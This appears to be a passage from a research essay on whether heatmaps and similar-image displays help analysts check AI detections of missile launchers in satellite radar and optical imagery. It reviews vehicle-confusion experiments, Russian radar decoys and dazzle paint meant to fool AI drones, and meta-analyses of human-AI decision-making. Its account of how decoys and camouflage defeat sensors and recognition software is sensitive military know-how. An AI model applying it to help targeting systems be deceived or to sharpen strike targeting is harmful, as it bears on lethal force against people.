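A false alarm meant reporting a launcher when there was only a carrier, or clicking on the wrong object when a launcher was present. The published figures do not all agree, since separate averages for the two halves of the group have people finding 95 and 98 per cent of the launchers. By any of these figures, people seldom made mistakes. Adding more carriers slowed them by about 0.3 seconds but did not make them less accurate or less confident.

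See and colleagues conclude that the M-548 carrier was "not particularly confusing". Even at the coarser resolution, the launcher spanned about 11 resolvable steps and the carrier only about 5. The gun on the carrier's cab also produced a distinctive "tail" in the radar image. Launchers were harder to recognise from the front or rear, where the difference in length and the gun's "tail" were less visible.

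The conditions were also easy, because the vehicles always stood in the open and people saw the same images repeatedly. People found 90 per cent of the launchers in the first round and 99 per cent in the last, although this improvement may have been due to chance. In the 1997 Air Force experiment with real radar images, people had much more trouble, especially when the vehicles were among scattered pines.

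If software labelled an M-548 "missile launcher", people like these could probably reject the label without an explanation. A display would help little, though it could still do harm, as similar images did when people misread easy sports photographs. A useful test of displays needs vehicles that people confuse. See and colleagues suggest the M-520, a wheeled lorry 9.8 metres long.

### Measuring how alike two vehicles are

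Researchers can estimate in advance which vehicles people will confuse. See and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by O'Kane, Biederman and colleagues, who arranged 15 military vehicles in a branching tree. The first branch separated wheeled vehicles from tracked ones, and later branches separated them by parts such as a gun or a cargo bed. The distance between two vehicles was the number of branching points between them. Two light vehicles that differed only in whether the cab had doors were 1 apart, and one of them was 9 from a T-62 tank.

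Eighteen tank gunners then named the vehicles in thermal images. When they gave a specific name, it was wrong 45 per cent of the time. A quarter of these confusions were between vehicles separated by a distance of 1, and fewer than 5 per cent were between vehicles separated by a distance of 9. Confusion was less frequent at greater distances (correlation −0.88). The Scud launcher and the M-548 are far apart by this measure, since the launcher has wheels and a missile and the M-548 has tracks, a cargo bed and a gun.

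The method could help design a similar-image display. For each launcher, the software could show the vehicles that differ from it in the fewest visible parts and mark those parts. This would work less well in coarse radar images, where a reviewer may see only size and shape. It might not work at all against a good decoy, because the builder tries to reproduce every part the sensor can show.

People can also mistake one vehicle for another more often than the reverse. See and colleagues cite a study of vehicle silhouettes in which people usually named an Abrams tank correctly, but called an experimental tank "Abrams" as often as they gave its right name. A test of displays should therefore measure separately how often people mistake tankers for launchers and how often they mistake launchers for tankers.

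### The Danish exercise and new radar decoys

In June 2026 the Danish armed forces tested decoys and concealment against the radar satellites of ICEYE, a Finnish company. Some decoys were metal and imitated the radar reflections of real equipment. This account comes from *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* by ICEYE, which sells the imagery. Neither the Danish armed forces nor an independent observer appears to have published results.

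ICEYE explains that something shaped like a tank can look quite different from a real tank on radar, because the reflections depend on material, geometry and internal structure. It says that separating decoys from targets takes good images, repeated views from different angles and capable recognition software. It does not state how many decoys the Danes set out, how many of them passed for real, or how many real vehicles its analysts or software took for decoys. All three numbers matter, since someone who called every vehicle a decoy would catch every decoy but get every real vehicle wrong.

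In ICEYE's account, Major General Jan Dam, who commands the Danish air and space force, says that "targets can be distinguished day and night", but he doesn't say how often the metal decoys succeeded. ICEYE doesn't mention heatmaps or similar images either, so the exercise provides evidence about the sensor but not about explanations. The Danes can use their data from the exercise to improve their decoys and concealment, and ICEYE can use its data to improve its recognition software.

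Three months later, Intelligence Online's *Le renseignement militaire ukrainien sollicite Iceye face aux nouveaux leurres radar russes* (2026) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence had seen more false positives in radar satellite images of high-value targets. The agency blamed a new generation of Russian decoys and approached its supplier, ICEYE, about adapting how the satellites collect images. The Russian manufacturer Rusbal now treats the skin of its inflatable decoys so that they give a credible radar return.

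The same agency has said that radar helps distinguish real equipment from decoys, according to United24 Media's *How a Crowdfunded Ukrainian Satellite Became a Nightmare for Russia's War Machine*. Both statements can be true, because radar can expose a decoy designed to fool a camera but loses some of this advantage when builders start designing for radar.

### Painted jets, tyres and striped lorries

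Other Russian decoys in the war have been much simpler. At Kirovske airfield in occupied Crimea, Russian forces painted fighter jets on the concrete, according to an assessment reported in UNN's *British intelligence*. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, thinks such pictures were probably meant to draw off attack drones that use simple cameras to recognise the shape of an aircraft (RUSI, *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, 2024).

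A reviewer could catch a painted decoy by noticing that the jet has no height and casts no shadow. The reviewer's judgement is the main protection against such decoys, but a heatmap with red along the painted wings could weaken it by seeming to confirm the detection.

Some Russian decoys may be aimed at people as well. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes an imitation launcher that Russian troops left in plain view near well-hidden working equipment. Vehicle tracks around such a site could be real, so a reviewer who checked the surroundings might find further support for the wrong detection. The reviewer might study the imitation without the real equipment nearby ever appearing on the screen.

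Russian forces have also disguised real equipment. They began laying tyres on bombers in about August 2023 and were painting lorries with white stripes or leaf-like swirls by mid-2026 (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

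Such disguises mainly cause the software to miss targets, and an explanation attached to a detection cannot reveal these misses. If the software detects a striped lorry but mislabels it, a heatmap with red on the stripes might help the reviewer see why.

It is uncertain how well these measures work. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases that had flat decoy aircraft and tyre-covered planes. Africk reports in *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft* that neither lured the drones away from their targets, and that analysts at the intelligence company Janes counted 22 aircraft damaged or destroyed. The attack does not show whether recognition software could tell the decoys from real aircraft, because people planned it and may have known where the bombers were.

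Newdick says the effect of the striped paint is not yet known, and points out that the stripes make a lorry easier for a person to spot. Someone could also train a drone to hunt for the stripes. AI experts quoted by Chapple in *Zebra Trucks* expect any vivid pattern to work only for a short time.

### Other sensors and other angles

Explanations can themselves be manipulated, so a reviewer who suspects a decoy has good reason to look for evidence that does not come from the model.

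A second sensor is the most obvious source of further evidence. Paint that confuses an ordinary camera may have little effect on an infrared one, especially at longer wavelengths, according to Newdick. An expert in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) adds that the paint's effect depends heavily on whether the drone also uses a thermal camera and whether the paint reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

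Radar has had some success against disguised ships. Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* shows software from the Polish company SATIM distinguishing classes of Russian warship in a radar image of Sevastopol, including a ship with new camouflage. Naval News also reports that Russia's use of barges with radar reflectors to disrupt imaging of ports and bridges is generally thought to have failed. However, the ships in the SATIM example look similar to the human eye, so a reviewer might have to rely on the software to tell them apart.

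A second sensor helps most when a decoy that fools one sensor is no more likely to fool the other. Suppose decoys pass for real in 60 per cent of optical images and 30 per cent of radar images. If the two results are unrelated, both sensors fail in 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent, of cases. If the decoys that fool the radar also fool the camera, as is intended with inflatables that have treated skins, both fail in 30 per cent of cases, which is no better than radar alone.

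Repeat passes give the reviewer more chances to spot a flaw in a decoy, because a vehicle's bright points change with the viewing angle and a decoy has to look right from every side. In the Air Force experiment, people recognised launchers better at an angle than head-on or tail-on, so a second view could settle a doubtful first one. This support is indirect, because the vehicles were not decoys and people never combined several views of the same vehicle. ICEYE recommends repeat passes based on its own experience and gives no figures for how much they help.

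They also take time. ICEYE's founder, Rafał Modrzewski, has said that its satellites can photograph the same target 20 to 24 times a day, or about once an hour, United24 Media reports. A mobile launcher can leave for a safe site within three to five minutes of firing, according to See and colleagues. The next image may therefore show an empty clearing. That would be some evidence that the launcher was real, although soldiers can move decoys too.

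### Stored decoys and "none of these"

A similar-image display could include pictures of known decoys. The software would have to search beyond the predicted class, or put decoys in their own class and always show the most similar one. Exercises like the Danish one could supply the pictures, since the people who set out the decoys know which vehicles are fake.

The evidence for this idea is indirect. In the bird experiment by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, lay people who saw several likely species accepted fewer wrong labels but also fewer correct ones, and the same could happen with decoys. If a decoy closely resembles a real launcher, the reviewer will see a stored picture of a decoy beside new images of either one. The reviewer may become more suspicious of everything without getting better at telling them apart. The stored picture helps only if it shows a difference, such as a seam or a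 missing axle, that is visible at the new image's resolution.

The model could also have the option of answering "none of these". One simple way is to measure the distance d from the new image to its nearest stored image and set a limit τ:

if d > τ, answer "none of these"; otherwise, give the usual label

With a distance limit of 3, the software would label a striped lorry at a distance of 5.2 "none of these" and could send it to an analyst as an unfamiliar vehicle. Without this option, a model has to assign every vehicle to a type from its training, as Shaya's network did with vehicles at unfamiliar angles.

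Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas says that striped paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the training images. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he expects the effect to fade once developers retrain the software on thousands of striped vehicles. Until then, an AI that encounters a striped lorry "may not realize what it is looking at", he says in the laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). He describes the problem that "none of these" is meant to solve but does not report a test of that solution.

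The option is much less promising against a good decoy. An inflatable launcher at a distance of 1.5 from the nearest real one is well within the limit, so the software would still label it a launcher. Lowering the limit to 1 would catch it, but would also reject any real launcher that was more than 1 from the stored images because it stood at an unusual angle or under a net. Metal decoys like those in the Danish exercise are even harder to catch, because their builders try to make the distance from the real object as small as possible.

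## Reviews of many studies, and theories of when explanations help

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results on both heatmaps and similar images. Reviews that pool many experiments can show whether the results follow a pattern. The most relevant review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* by Romy Müller, an engineering psychologist at TU Dresden, focuses on heatmaps. Two larger analyses cover every kind of explanation but are less informative about images.

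### Sixty-eight studies of heatmaps

In February 2024, Müller searched four databases for studies that measured how heatmaps affect people's performance on tasks with images. Each study had to use real software and real heatmaps, and compare the heatmaps with something else. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only about half of the 68 qualifying studies reported a statistical test.

Forty-seven of them compared heatmaps with no explanation.

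| Outcome reported for at least one condition or measure | Share of the 47 studies |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps helped | 55% |
| Heatmaps made no difference | 70% |
| Heatmaps did harm | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many studies reported several outcomes. A study in which heatmaps helped overall but did harm in one condition counts in both rows. Müller therefore warns against reading much into the percentages and looks for what separated good results from bad ones.

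Whether heatmaps helped depended most on the task. They often helped people judge the model, especially when looking for a bias. Müller found no convincing benefit when people classified the images themselves, whether the images were easy or hard. Most of the studies that did report such a benefit had compared heatmaps with a very weak alternative, such as random guessing.

Heatmaps usually helped people judge the model when it was wrong, but for people judging the image, they helped only when the model was right. This is discouraging for target review, where the display is supposed to help reviewers reject wrong detections. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps improved diagnosis only when the disease was present, and led physicians to report disease in normal images.

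Müller's division does not fit the reviewer's job neatly, however. Müller classes some experiments in which people accepted or rejected a label as judging the model and others as judging the image, and acknowledges that the difference is small.

Heatmaps helped people understand errors caused by a spurious cue in a separate part of the picture, but not confusions between classes that look alike. This agrees with the experiments on huskies and foxes by Colin and colleagues, but the agreement is not independent support because the review includes those experiments. The review also includes work by Adebayo, Alqaraawi, Kim, Nguyen and their colleagues that earlier sections described.

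Heatmaps were consistently useful in teaching. In two studies, learners received heatmaps as feedback while they practised telling similar classes apart, and then classified new images more accurately. Heatmaps might therefore help an armed force more in a course on recognising launchers than on the screen where analysts review detections.

The review contains less about similar images. In 25 studies, researchers compared ordinary heatmaps with extended heatmaps or other explanations, and the ordinary heatmaps did worse in 76 per cent of them. Müller cautions that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method. In one of the exceptions, Cau and colleagues found that people did better with heatmaps than with examples when the model was wrong but certain, which is the case a reviewer has most reason to fear. Explanations that showed both which parts of the image the model used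 and what it detected there, for instance through similar images, beat ordinary heatmaps in every study that tested them.

None of the studies with specialist images used overhead imagery. Six used medical images, one used chess positions and one, by Richard and colleagues, used sonar images of mines. Sonar images are the closest to radar images, since both are built from reflections and take training to read. Heatmaps did not make the sonar experts more accurate. Müller also had to leave out studies of finding targets, because they compared people who had both the AI and its heatmaps with people who had neither. The review therefore can't show whether heatmaps help an analyst search a wide scene.

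### Experiments that combine people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. To compare different tasks, they converted each result to a common scale:

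g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

A g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give them less attention.

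This analysis is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. It compares experiments with different tasks, people and software, and those differences could hide an effect. It also records only whether there was an explanation, so a heatmap counts the same as a paragraph of text. And an overall score can hide a rise in the number of wrong answers people accept.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI was 73 per cent accurate at both classifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People classified 81 per cent of the birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On the reviews they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI's own 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues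 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

If so, skilled analysts can add the most when the software is less accurate than they are. Once the software is more accurate, their decisions could lower overall accuracy, although Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. The experiments with birds and hotel reviews also included a version with satellite images, but the analysis gives no separate estimate for overhead imagery.

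In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The comparison is exploratory and does not distinguish between explanation formats. It also excludes ordinary image classifiers, because they are not generative AI.

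If people score higher with software than alone, that also doesn't show that they caught more errors, because accepting every answer from software more accurate than they are would raise their score too.

Neither analysis estimates the effect of similar images separately. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) is a broad survey of how researchers define, design and measure explanations. It covers 100 articles but does not assess how much explanations improve decisions.

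### Whether the person can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that results vary because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If software reports only that a path leads to the exit, the person has to solve the maze to check, but if the software draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

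Fok and Weld list 29 pairings of a task and an explanation from published experiments and rate whether each explanation allowed verification. They count a pairing as a success if people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone.

| Explanation allowed verification | Pairings | Better than people or AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld rate heatmaps and nearest neighbours as explanations that do not allow verification.

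The match looks almost perfect, but Fok and Weld made the ratings themselves after the results were public, which makes it easier for a theory to fit. The five successes involved mazes and written questions, not photographs. Fok and Weld's standard is also stricter than target review requires. If a person has to approve every target anyway, a display is useful when it helps that person catch more errors, even if the software alone would have been more accurate overall.

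The theory helps explain why heatmaps did harm in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues when either the label or the heatmap was good, but not both, since in neither case could the person verify the answer. A reviewer who sees a poor heatmap on a real launcher learns something about the model but still has to identify the vehicle from scratch.

In a variation on the maze, there are three exits and the person must say which has the shortest path. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, because another path might be shorter, but that drawing all three would. They have not tested this. By the same reasoning, showing only similar images of launchers cannot rule out that the target is a tanker, but showing images of both types might settle the question. The bird experiment with neighbours from several classes gives this idea some support,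 although much of the change there came from people becoming stricter.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of overreliance, which counts every wrong answer a person accepts. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI could be expected to do better than the person, even if the AI turned out to be wrong. An analyst who accepts a decoy that no available image could have exposed has not necessarily been careless. The number of wrong detections accepted still matters because it determines how many wrong targets get through, but it does not fairly measure the analyst's diligence.

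### Whether checking costs less than it is worth

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a choice between accepting the AI's answer, which takes no effort, and checking it, which does. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people have no new reason to check.

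They tested this in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. In the main task, people had to work out which of four possible exits was the true exit of a maze. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time. It explained its answer with a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

| Study | People | Change | Effect on overreliance |
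|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted path added to the AI's answer | Lower in the largest mazes, no clear difference in the others |
| 2 | 340 | Path highlighted instead of described in words | Lower in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 | Path turned blue after crossing a wall | Fell to zero |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Lower |
| 5 | 76 | Choice between more pay and an explanation | Not measured |

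The second and third studies reused many of the first study's participants, so the participant counts in the rows add up to more than 731. In the largest mazes, the estimated effect of the highlighted path was 1.74 (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no effect. With the written directions ("left, up, right"), overreliance was about the same as with no explanation. Only 15 people saw the blue path, so the zero in the third study is a rough estimate.

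In the fifth study, people evidently valued an explanation more when it saved them more work. They could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one.

These studies show that an explanation can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were very favourable. The path contained everything needed to check the answer, and a wrong path always had a visible fault, such as crossing a wall. A heatmap on a detected fuel tanker has no equivalent sign of error. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that heatmaps on images give less complete information than a path through a maze. The maze studies are also one of the five successes that Fok and Weld list, so the two theories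 share some of their best evidence.

Both theories fit the main pattern in Müller's review. A heatmap that highlights a bird's wing neither lets people verify the species nor saves them much work. The heatmaps of Siemens circuit boards helped workers verify the machine's answer and saved them work, because they had a faultless board for comparison. The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is a weaker test of the two theories, because any theory in which explanations seldom help would predict a small average effect.

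Harm is harder to explain by the effort of checking alone. If a display doesn't help people check, they should do as well as they would without it, as they did with the written directions. Yet about 14 of the studies in Müller's review reported some harm, and neighbours led lay people to accept more wrong dog labels. A display can also change how likely an error seems, and therefore whether checking seems worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not measure this because they tried to keep the effects of trust out of their experiments.

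### Checking the launcher in four minutes or less

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Software labels 100 vehicles "missile launcher". Eighty are launchers, ten are fuel tankers and ten are errors caused by gravel tracks. Checking a vehicle's type from the image alone takes 4 minutes, because the analyst has to measure it, count the axles and look up reference pictures. A heatmap takes 0.2 minutes to read and shortens the check to 3.5 minutes by highlighting the cylinder. Showing labelled images of the two most likely types beside the detection shortens the check to 1.5 minutes.

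Suppose that a check catches 80 per cent of errors and never rejects a real launcher. The analyst checks a detection if

p × 0.8 × B > t

where p is the chance that the detection is wrong, B is the number of minutes the analyst thinks it worth spending to catch one error, and t is the time for the check. With p at 0.2 and B at 15, checking is worth 2.4 minutes. The analyst will not spend 4 minutes on the image alone, but will spend 1.5 minutes with the labelled images.

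The heatmap also changes p, the chance that a detection is wrong. Suppose it is red on the vehicle for 90 per cent of launchers and tankers but only 20 per cent of the gravel errors. Of the 83 detections with red on the vehicle, 11 are wrong, so p falls to 0.13 and a check is worth only 1.6 minutes. Of the other 17, nine are wrong and a check is worth 6.4 minutes, so the analyst checks only those.

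| | Image alone | Heatmap | Images of the two likeliest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections checked if B is 15 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Wrong detections accepted, of 20 | 20 | about 13 | 4 |
| Detections checked if B is 30 | 100 | 17 | 100 |
| Wrong detections accepted, of 20 | 4 | about 13 | 4 |

The heatmap helps a hurried analyst, who would otherwise check nothing. But it leads a careful analyst, for whom B is 30, to accept about nine more wrong detections, because red on the vehicle makes the check seem unnecessary. The careful analyst spends about 80 minutes on the batch instead of 400, so anyone who measured only speed might consider the heatmap a great success.

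The labelled images work well for both analysts, but this result depends on the checking times, which nobody has measured for target review. If the heatmap shortened the check to 3 minutes, the careful analyst would keep checking everything. The images would also save less time if the true type were not among the two shown, or if the picture were too coarse to show the difference. Against good decoys, a check might catch only one error in ten. With B at 15, the check would then be worth 0.3 minutes, too little to justify it even with the labelled images.

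Fok and Weld's theory leads to a similar ranking for a different reason. Labelled images of both types could let the analyst verify the answer, while a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not which type the target is. On Fok and Weld's account, a heatmap should seldom improve a decision unless it exposes an obvious flaw. On the cost account, it could still help by showing a hurried analyst which detections to check. An experiment could compare the theories by timing analysts' checks with each display and recording which detections they chose to check.

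### Model testing and later investigation

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about individual cases. They think explanations may be better suited to finding faults in models, auditing them and meeting legal requirements. Müller's review supports using explanations to find faults. In interviews, AI developers described using heatmaps to form and test ideas about what a model relied on. But some stopped looking once they had found one apparent problem in a few examples, so a developer who noticed that a model seemed to rely on a gravel track could miss a second fault.

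Explanations could also help after a mistaken strike, when investigators want to know why the software labelled a lorry as a launcher. They could compute a heatmap then, if someone had kept the image and the exact version of the model. To understand why the analyst accepted the label, they would also need a record of what the screen displayed. Neither purpose requires analysts to see a heatmap with every detection.

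### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An armed force can change the order of work instead of the display. According to Fok and Weld, an explanation can anchor people who see it before forming their own view, pulling their judgement towards the AI's answer. An analyst could identify the vehicle and record the answer before seeing the AI's label and any explanation.

Related procedures have had mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to encourage people to think harder, such as delaying the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its correct ones. They performed best with the procedures they liked and trusted least. Part of the improvement on wrong answers may therefore have come from a stricter threshold for accepting any AI answer, which would also lead people to reject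 more real targets.

Seeing the case before the advice does not fully protect people from wrong advice either. Physicians in the Johns Hopkins and Maryland experiment saw the case first, but when the advice was wrong, most of their diagnoses were wrong too. The experiment did not test the opposite order, so the physicians might have done even worse if they had seen the advice from the start.

A stronger version would divide the work so that the software finds the vehicles and the analyst names their types without seeing the software's labels. A second analyst could then examine the cases where the two disagreed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, and the average result was too uncertain to interpret (g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87). In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results relative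 to people alone (p = 0.005) and to the better of people and AI (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues see this result as a reason to run controlled experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

At 4 minutes each, judging 100 detections independently would take more than six and a half hours, so a unit might reserve the procedure for detections that could lead to a strike, or for a random sample. If analysts rejected 12 of 20 wrong detections in the sample before seeing a heatmap and only 9 afterwards, their commander would know that the display was doing harm. Judging first is unlikely to help against a good decoy, because the analyst would probably also mistake it for a launcher at first.
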